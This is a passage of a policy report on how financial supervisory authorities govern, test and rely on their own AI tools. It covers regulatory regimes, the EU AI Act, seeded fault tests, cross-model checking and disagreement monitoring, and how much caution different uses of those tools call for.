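The revised American guidance of April 2026 is the most permissive. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves generative and agentic AI to each bank's general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds of AI.

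| | UK | Canada | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Banks and similar firms with approved internal capital models | All federally regulated financial institutions | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Timing | In effect since May 2024 | Takes effect in May 2027 | Issued in April 2026 |
| Generative AI | Covered if it meets the definition of a model | Covered | Excluded |
| Independent review | Expected | Expected | Sound practice, not enforceable |
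| Binds the supervisor itself | No | No | No |

An authority could still adopt the same practices voluntarily. If it used an LLM to check banks' recovery plans and followed the Canadian guideline, it would record the tool's owner, vendor, version, approved uses and known limitations. Someone outside the development team would review the tool before use and again whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model. The authority would also need to plan how to check recovery plans if the service failed. If an examiner also wanted to use the tool to rate board minutes, the authority would first have to assess that use.

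Symmetry would achieve much less in the United States, because it is only as demanding as the rules for firms, and the federal guidance sets no specific standard for banks' LLMs. An authority could satisfy the principle with very weak controls. For powerful new tools, authorities would do better to base their controls on the harm that a mistake could cause.

### What the EU AI Act requires of authorities

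Unlike the model-risk rules, the European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. An authority is a "provider" if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" if it uses one. An authority that builds its own chatbot for staff would normally be both.

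Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exam grading, decisions on welfare benefits and several kinds of police work, but not the supervision of financial firms. A tool that a supervisor uses to check a credit-scoring model for bias is therefore generally not on the list, even though a model that scores people's creditworthiness is.

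Some supervisors' tools could still count as high-risk because of how staff use them. The list covers AI that helps a court apply the law to the facts of a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The chatbot in Prenio's survey that searches past disputes between firms and customers might qualify if an EU authority used it to help decide new cases. A tool that evaluates the reliability of evidence could also be high-risk if a securities regulator uses it to investigate insider dealing as a crime.

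The ECB's Heimdall is harder to classify. The list includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, and Heimdall helps supervisors assess candidates for bank boards. But the bank chooses the candidate, and the supervisor only decides whether that person is suitable. It is unclear whether this counts as selection under the Act.

Before a public body first uses most of the high-risk systems on the list, it must assess their effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. For the ECB and other EU institutions, that is the European Data Protection Supervisor, so an outside body would oversee a high-risk tool at the ECB. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system on the list helps to make decisions about them. This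 duty protects individuals and would not help a lending company.

These obligations do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as the most important practical change in the July 2026 amendment. The requirements for high-risk uses on the list will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless a significant design change makes the requirements apply sooner. An authority that introduced a high-risk tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before most of the requirements applied.

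The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also weakens a duty that covers even authorities' ordinary chatbots. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support staff in developing that understanding, which is a much easier duty to satisfy.

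Another change lets providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amending law gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permit and licence applications, which can wrongly shut out particular groups. The AI agent that Chiu and Prenio describe, which can approve firms' regulatory applications, could pose a similar risk. An EU authority with such an agent would have a legal basis for testing how it treats applicants from different ethnic groups, but the new provision does not require it to do so.

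### What authorities have in place

Few authorities report formal checks on their own AI. Resch, in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion article, quotes these figures from the State of SupTech Report 2025:

| Arrangement for AI in supervision | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| No formal governance or ethical framework | 37% |
| Compulsory training in ethical AI for developers and users | 12% |
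| Regular ethical audits | 6% |
| Published reports on how AI affects supervisory decisions | 5% |
| Explicit alignment with international standards, such as the EU AI Act | 4% |
| A framework made specifically for suptech | 3% |

The 37% may be less alarming than it looks, because about a third of authorities were not exploring AI and so had little need for rules on AI tools. Resch does not say how many of the authorities without a framework use AI. The low figures for audits and transparency reports are more worrying, because 67% of authorities were at least exploring AI. Even if all the authorities that hold regular ethical audits were among those 67%, they would make up only about one in eleven of that group.

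An ethical audit also differs from a test of accuracy. Auditors might confirm that a tool protects personal data and treats applicants fairly without counting the troubled banks it missed. An authority might also test its tool thoroughly but call the work validation instead of an ethical audit. The 6% therefore does not measure how many authorities know their tools' error rates.

Only 8.1% of authorities named the risk of algorithmic bias or discrimination as a barrier to deployment, and 18% named the difficulty of explaining AI's output. Resch suspects that authorities with weak governance underreport ethical risks because they won't find bias if they don't look for it. That is plausible, but the question was about barriers, and an authority that worries about bias but deploys a tool anyway might not name it as one.

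The FCA has one of the clearest arrangements. According to Resch, it has set up a hub for data and AI risk, and its ethics framework requires an independent evaluation of every AI use before deployment. British banks must do something similar before they use a model. Resch does not specify whether the evaluators come from another FCA team or from outside. An internal team can still challenge a model effectively if it has the skill to find faults and the authority to stop a launch. But one evaluation before deployment is not enough if a vendor later changes the model.

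The Bank of Tanzania is at an earlier stage. It has asked a new AI and data hub to write guidelines on transparency, fairness and accountability. FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, wants a human in the loop for every significant intervention.

Outsiders can examine the Federal Reserve's stress-test models much more closely now that it publishes their equations. Publishing an LLM's instructions would not let them trace its reasoning in the same way.

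Parliaments and national audit offices could provide a check that the authority does not control. In one modest example, an Australian Senate inquiry heard from ASIC's chair about the agency's failed trial of a summarising tool. Parliaments and audit offices are better suited to asking whether an authority tests its tools than to testing each tool themselves. An audit office could select ten tools and ask for each one's error rate, date of last review and responsible official. It could do this without publishing anything about individual banks.

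Authorities could also borrow a proposal that MSP Advisory made for firms. Before a firm deploys AI where a failure would do serious harm, a named executive would accept the remaining risk in writing, and again after each important change. The firm's records would have to let an outside examiner reconstruct the decision without help from the people who made it. At an authority, the head of supervision could sign. Having to sign might prompt the head to ask for the tool's error rate first, though it would not make the tool itself more accurate.

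### A lender flagged without reasons

Suppose a supervisor's AI tool analyses decisions by the lending models of 50 firms and puts one lender's risk of ethnic bias at 91%, but can't explain the score. FinTech Global reports that several authorities are "quietly using AI to supervise AI", but doesn't name them.

If a supervisor's model flags a lender and the supervisor only opens an inspection, the lender probably has no formal decision to appeal against. It may still have to hand over thousands of loan files because of a score it never sees. This is a burden, but supervisors also open inspections after anonymous tips, which can be just as unreliable. The score is an acceptable reason to look more closely if the authority knows how often such flags are wrong.

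A fine or an order to change the lending model needs much more. FinTech Global describes firms as entitled to understand, challenge and seek review of findings against them. Procedures differ between countries, but the lender should at least be able to demand the following before the decision becomes final:

- the rule it allegedly broke, and the loans and period in question
- the evidence that supports the finding, apart from the score
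- a chance to reply, and written reasons that deal with its reply.

The lender has a weaker claim to see the tool's code and instructions, and supervisors would normally have to withhold other lenders' data. The supervisor can avoid much of this dispute by building a case that does not depend on the tool. For example, examiners could compare 500 applicants from an ethnic minority with 500 from the majority who have similar incomes, debts and payment records. If the lender approved 58% of the minority applicants and 70% of the others, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

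The lender can contest the details of this comparison, which it can't do with a score of 91%. It might point out that the examiners ignored how long applicants had held their jobs. If the examiners match applicants on that as well and the approval rates become 64% and 66%, chance could easily explain the difference, and the supervisor should drop the finding. If the gap stays at 12 points, the supervisor has a much stronger case and can defend it without mentioning the tool.

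If a model gives a score without reasons, a supervisor should not ask an LLM to write them afterwards, because such explanations are unreliable. If examiners can't find sound evidence that doesn't depend on the tool, they should not penalise the lender.

Staff who neither built the tool nor worked on the case should review the finding first. The lender can then usually appeal to a tribunal or court, depending on the country. Judges may defer to an authority's technical judgement, so a good internal review matters even where the lender can appeal. Reviewers will need the original data, the output and the exact version of the model. If the authority kept only the score and the vendor has since withdrawn that version, nobody can repeat the analysis.

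A supervisory authority makes its own decisions and has to defend them, whether the analysis came from an examiner, a spreadsheet or an LLM. FinTech Global therefore probably overstates the uncertainty when it says no jurisdiction has settled who is liable if an automated supervisory decision causes harm. The authority would also struggle to blame a vendor, because regulators generally hold firms accountable for harm even when a third party supplied the AI. FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds* quotes this finding from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

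Many countries protect supervisors from claims for damages when they act in good faith, partly so that fear of lawsuits does not stop them from confronting powerful banks. A lender might therefore get a fine cancelled but receive nothing for lost business or legal costs. An authority that relied on a poorly tested tool may have been careless without acting in bad faith, which is usually harder to prove. Whether the authority could recover money from the tool's vendor would depend on their contract.

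Borrowers are in a worse position if the tool makes the opposite mistake and clears a lender that discriminates. The supervisor may then make no decision that anyone could appeal, and the rejected applicants may never learn that a tool examined the lender.

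## When AI-assisted supervision can be relied on

An authority can find out whether an AI tool is good enough for a particular job, even though every tool makes some mistakes. It needs to test the tool on that job, visit firms the tool did not flag, and use checks that are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. It also needs to track how often the checks disagree and test the tool again whenever it changes. How much of this work is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

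### Known accuracy on the task

Authorities often rely on AI tools when no one has measured how many faults the tools miss. The most direct way to measure this is a seeded test, in which examiners plant known faults and count how many the tool finds.

To test a tool that reviews recovery plans, examiners alter copies of some plans they have already checked closely. They might delete the paragraph on who runs payments in a crisis, or change a figure so that it contradicts a table. They record each change, mix the altered plans with unaltered ones, and run the tool on all of them with its usual settings. Examiners can test an LLM judge that grades a lender's chatbot in the same way, by writing answers that break the rules, for example by quoting the wrong interest rate, and mixing them with good ones.

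Suppose the tool finds all 60 planted faults. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a tool that misses a few percent of faults can get through 60 by luck. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all 60 is

(1 − m)^60

This falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%, so the authority can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. If the tool misses one fault, the limit rises to nearly 8%. For the authority to show that the miss rate is below 1%, the tool would have to find about 300 faults without missing any.

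The result applies only to faults like those planted. For example, a test that deletes 60 paragraphs doesn't measure whether the tool would notice a paragraph that is present but false. The formula also assumes that the faults are independent, so 60 faults in five plans from the same bank provide less evidence than 60 faults in 60 different plans.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a larger test on 30 software texts containing 150 planted errors of five kinds. The strongest LLM reviewer found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions. An overall score would have hidden this weakness, and supervisors often most need to find omissions. An authority should therefore report the miss rate for each kind of error.

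Song's test also had flaws that an authority could avoid. The texts contained some defects that nobody had planted, and the test counted it as a false alarm when a reviewer found one. The automatic scoring could also credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. Examiners should read the tool's flags themselves before scoring them. An LLM planted the errors in Song's test, so they may not resemble the mistakes that people make.

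The unaltered files matter too, because a tool's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags when problems are rare. To show that its false alarm rate is below 1%, the tool must check about 300 clean files without flagging any. If an examiner needs two hours to plant each fault or to confirm that a file is clean, 60 faults and 300 clean files would take her about 18 weeks. Small authorities could share the work, as long as they keep the files from vendors, who could tune their tools to those files.

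The authority should decide what score is good enough before it sees the results. The Financial Stability Board recommends this to firms, and its June 2026 draft describes a bank that tested a machine learning model for its trading business. The bank kept its existing method because the model did not consistently beat it. Supervisors should make the same kind of comparison by giving some of the seeded files to examiners who work without the tool.

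### Inspecting firms the tool did not flag

A seeded test can include only faults that somebody thought of. Visits to unflagged firms can reveal the others, but they are expensive.

In the earlier example of 2,000 firms, the tool missed 4 of the 20 troubled ones, which were hidden among 1,786 unflagged firms. If examiners visit n of those firms at random, the chance that they include none of the four is roughly

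((1,786 − n) / 1,786)^4

The chance of finding none of the four falls to 5% when n is about 940. At three days a visit, that would take about 13 examiners a whole year. Even then, the authority might find only one of the four, and it would learn little about the other three from that one.

Random visits are much better at detecting a very poor tool than at measuring how well a good one works. If the tool had missed 184 troubled firms instead of 4, 100 random visits would find about ten of them on average, and the chance of finding none would be well under one in 10,000. If 100 visits find no troubled firms, the authority can be 95% confident that the tool has missed no more than about 50. This limit is loose but much better than none, and the visits would occupy fewer than two examiners for a year.

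Examiners can improve their odds of finding a missed firm by looking where misses are likely. Suppose three of the four missed firms are among the 300 that scored just below the tool's threshold. About 190 visits to that group would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one. These visits would miss any troubled firm that scored far below the threshold, so some visits should remain fully random. Examiners should also not know whether the tool flagged the firm they are visiting, or they may examine unflagged firms less closely.

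Random checks take far less work when a supervisor is examining a firm's AI, because each check covers one answer instead of a whole firm. In the earlier test of a lender's chatbot, 10 of the 922 answers that the LLM judge did not flag were bad. An examiner who reads about 240 of those 922 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer. At five minutes per answer, that takes about 20 hours.

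### Checks that fail for different reasons

When the overseeing model resembles the one it oversees, both may fail to catch the same mistake. The obvious remedy is to use a checker from a different model family and vendor. Recent experiments give some indication of how much this helps, though none of them used a financial supervisor's tool.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. One model solved a problem and another judged whether the answer was right. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and 96% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain is six percentage points.

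Models gained more when their answers were checked by a model from a different family than by one from the same family, and they gained least from checking their own answers. The gains were smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a stronger checker will catch errors that both models tend to make.

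In Song's comparison, the model that wrote the texts reviewed them twice in fresh sessions and found 64 of the 150 planted errors (43%). One review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer together found 85 (57%). Both approaches used two reviews, so the gain did not come from extra attempts.

Some of the gain may have come from the outside model's strength, because two reviews by that model did almost as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The two reviews in the mixed pair also found more of the same errors than chance would predict. One found 56 errors and the other 64, so they would have shared about 24 if their successes were unrelated. They shared 35, and both missed another 65.

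*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar limit in difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers, could not identify the mistakes in stronger models' solutions. A supervisor that picks a weak checker because it comes from a different vendor may therefore be less protected than one that uses a strong checker from the firm's own vendor.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer to each of 1,000 questions was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many unrelated judges would carry as much information as the panel:

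effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Two such judges would be worth about 1.4 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different families barely reduced the correlation between them, and asking them to reason step by step increased it. People disagree on many of the questions, so the panel's error rates would probably be lower on plain facts. On a separate task with clear right answers, the panel got 93% right, but its nine votes were still equivalent to only two independent ones.

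A sensible authority would therefore add one strong model from another vendor and spend the rest of its money on checks that don't use language models. Rule-based programs can check figures such as interest rates. If a lender's chatbot tells borrowers it has paused their payments, examiners could phone 30 of them and ask whether the payments stopped. The borrowers' answers come from outside the lender, so errors in its records won't affect them.

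To test whether an AI checker is independent enough of the chatbot it checks, examiners can collect 100 confirmed mistakes by the chatbot, from complaints or their own reading but not from the checker's flags. They then write 100 mistakes of the same kinds themselves and give both sets to the checker. If it misses 30 of the chatbot's mistakes but only 5 of the examiners', the two models may share a blind spot. The chatbot's mistakes may instead be harder to see, so a few people should grade the same answers without AI. If those people catch nearly all the chatbot's mistakes, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation.

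A second vendor means another contract, another security review and another model to test, and it can bring new false alarms. In Song's test, outside reviewers sometimes flagged real features of another company's products as nonexistent, probably because the features were missing from their training data. A supervisor's checker could make the same mistake with a recent regulation. Combining models also won't settle what a vague standard such as "fair" means.

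### Upper and lower limits on disagreement

A checker can also get worse after it has passed its tests. To detect this, an authority can track how often the checker disagrees with the model it checks, and investigate when the rate is unusually high or low.

MSP Advisory illustrates the idea with a composite case study of a large bank, not a real event. The bank's LLM drafts credit summaries, and a model from a different vendor checks them. If the two disagree too often, people review a sample of the summaries. If they disagree too rarely, the bank treats this as a failure of the checker and investigates the checker. The case study gives no thresholds for either case.

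If a firm's model is wrong in 5% of decisions and a checker that makes unrelated errors is also wrong 5% of the time, the checker will disagree with the model on about 9.5% of decisions. In a sample of 1,000 decisions a month, chance alone would put that rate between about 7.6% and 11.4% in most months. A rule that starts a review only when the rate falls below 7% or rises above 12% would therefore rarely cause a needless review.

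If the checker's errors became strongly correlated with the firm's (a correlation of 0.5), the rate would fall to 4.75%, below the lower limit of 7%. It would also fall below 7% if the firm's model improved and was wrong in only 1% of decisions. Examiners can tell which has happened by planting mistakes in the sample, because a sound checker will still catch most of them.

They should do this even when the rate looks normal. If the firm's model began to get 10% of decisions wrong and the checker began to miss half of those errors, the checker would still dispute 9.5% of decisions, but undetected errors would have risen from 0.25% to 5% of all decisions. A checker that disputed 95 of every 1,000 decisions at random would also stay within the limits.

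Disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which answers to read. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answers and measured how probable it rated the words. When a wrong answer and a right answer from a broad knowledge test were paired at random, the second model rated the wrong one less probable 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

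The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text, and it requires no access to the firm's model. The models in the experiment were small, though, and on some questions with short factual answers the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide. A supervisor could use the method to decide which 200 of 10,000 chatbot answers to read, provided examiners also read some at random.

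For a tool that reads firms' documents, supervisors can track how often examiners overrule it. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking its work. Supervisors can find out which by planting mistakes in its output and seeing whether examiners catch them.

### Retesting after updates, and a fallback

A test result applies only to the version tested. When a vendor replaces the model behind a tool, the simplest check is to run the old seeded files through the new version. Suppose the old version found all 60 planted faults and the new one finds 55. If two equally good versions differed on five faults, the old one would be right on all five only about 3% of the time, so the update has probably made the tool worse. Because an LLM's answers vary, examiners should run both versions several times. They should also add new faults for each check, in case the vendor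 has seen the old ones.

The authority has to know when a vendor has updated its tool. The Financial Stability Board describes banks that require vendors to notify them of changes and that also check release notes for new AI features they haven't approved. An authority could also run the same 20 test files through the tool every morning and compare the results. This costs almost nothing and would reveal a large change that the vendor forgot to mention, although it could easily miss a small one.

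A tool can also get worse even if its model doesn't change. Bains and colleagues (2025) warn in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*, that AI models can degrade quickly if the data they receive differs from their training data. A new reporting form, a change in the law or a new kind of payment company is therefore also a reason to retest.

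If the vendor withdraws the model, the authority needs another way to do the work. Bains and colleagues say authorities that rely on outside vendors must have exit plans. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms line up another provider or be able to do the work by hand. A replacement model needs its own seeded test before an emergency. It may also be unavailable if both vendors rent computers from the same cloud company.

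When an AI tool is unavailable, staff can rarely check everything by hand. In the earlier example, checking every document would take about 25 people. An authority with five spare examiners could read only a fifth of the documents, so it must decide in advance which ones. It could rehearse by turning the tool off for a week, which would also show whether staff still know how to do the job.

Some authorities could run an openly available model on their own computers, so that no vendor could change or withdraw it. They would have to pay for the hardware and the staff to maintain it, and they might have to accept a weaker model.

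### Matching reliance to consequences

Few authorities could afford all these checks for every tool, and a tool that translates letters doesn't need them. The checks should depend on how the authority uses the output:

| Use of the output | What a mistake can do | What the authority needs first | Tools at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and triage | Waste time or hide a relevant document | Citations, a small seeded test, and staff who are free to ignore the tool | Athena, the rulebook chatbots, the ECB's search for similar findings |
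| Ranking | Leave a troubled firm unvisited | Measured misses and false alarms, some random visits, retests after updates | OSICredit, Veridic, the tool that reads payment companies' reports |
| Findings | Accuse a firm wrongly or clear it wrongly | All of the above, an independent check, and an examiner who verifies each finding at its source | Heimdall, the recovery plan tool, an LLM judge that grades a lender's chatbot |
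| Sanctions and other binding decisions | Fine an innocent firm or approve an unfit one | Evidence that supports the decision without the tool | The agent that can approve firms' applications |

The table lists the levels at which authorities use the tools or plan to use them. This doesn't mean that the tools have met the conditions. Most of the tools have no published error rate.

The same tool can move up the scale when supervisors use it for a different purpose. Supervisors in Prenio's survey use the tool for payment companies' reports to choose which companies to examine, which is ranking. They also use it to pick candidates for enforcement, where its output comes close to a finding. A miss rate that is tolerable for one use may be unacceptable for the other, so the authority should approve each use separately.

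Using AI to rank firms for examination deserves more caution than it usually gets, because examiners may never look at the firms it leaves off the list. A tool that drafts findings may be safer if an examiner checks every draft against the firm's own document, even though a finding is more serious than a ranking.

Staff can check the map of a board's discussion that the minutes-analysis tool produces against the minutes themselves, but no seeded test can establish how often the tool's rating of reputational risk is right. MSP Advisory proposes that if a firm can't write down an AI agent's limits in advance, the agent should do less important work until the firm can. By the same reasoning, supervisors could use the map to find passages worth reading and leave the rating out of the bank's file.

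The agent that can approve firms' applications already works at the top of the scale. A cautious authority could let the agent return incomplete applications but leave approvals to staff. If its recommendations proved reliable, the agent could approve routine requests, such as a change of address, and staff could recheck a random sample of those approvals.

Responsibility can also move to more senior people as a tool's potential impact increases. Bains and colleagues suggest that the business owner might remain accountable for a low-impact tool, while a board committee might assess and approve a high-impact one before deployment. This would add little work, because most tools are low-impact.

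### The case against strict conditions

Testing takes time, and firms are already adopting AI. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 65% of financial firms were using AI and another 25% were assessing it. CGAP, which works on access to finance in poorer countries, sees the speed of this change as a reason for authorities there to adopt AI too. Fernández and colleagues warn that supervisors who adopt AI slowly could become less able to assess firms' models and follow risks that develop quickly.

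Delaying the use of an AI tool can leave troubled firms undetected. In the example of 2,000 firms, 50 visits to flagged firms should find about three more serious problems than 50 random visits. If the authority makes 50 visits a year and spends two years validating the tool before using it, it will find about six fewer troubled firms, and the delay will not help those firms' customers.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to examiners, who already visit firms that look risky rather than choosing at random, so the gain from the tool would be smaller. But critics of strict conditions are right that when an imperfect tool isn't used, people seldom review files carefully. They often spend a few minutes on a long file, as in the Los Angeles debt cases, or don't review it at all.

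An authority should therefore give examiners the same seeded test as the tool. If they find 40 of 60 planted faults in the time they normally have and the tool finds 52, it would be unreasonable to reject the tool for missing eight. The authority should also compare which faults each of them missed. If the examiners caught six of the eight faults that the tool missed, using both would find 58, which is much better than using either alone.

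One good reason to demand more of a tool than of an examiner is that a tool's blind spot can affect every bank it covers. This matters most when the tool replaces human review, and much less when it reads documents that nobody would otherwise have opened.

Strict conditions could also widen the gap in supervision between countries. Central Banking's *IMF warns of AI adoption resulting in tiered supervision* reports a concern that advanced economies will adopt suptech while emerging economies may be unable to afford it. A requirement for two vendors and hundreds of seeded files would be hardest to meet for the authorities with the fewest examiners, which have the most to gain from a tool that works. Sharing test files and starting with uses that need little testing would help.

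Too much caution over low-stakes tools may even increase the risk. Supervisors already use public chatbots at their own discretion, and they will probably do so more if their authority takes two years to approve a search tool. The authority would do better to release the search tool after a short test, and to introduce a ranking tool early with 100 random visits a year as a safeguard. It should run the slow, expensive tests before it lets a tool's output count against a firm or clear a firm that nobody else will check.
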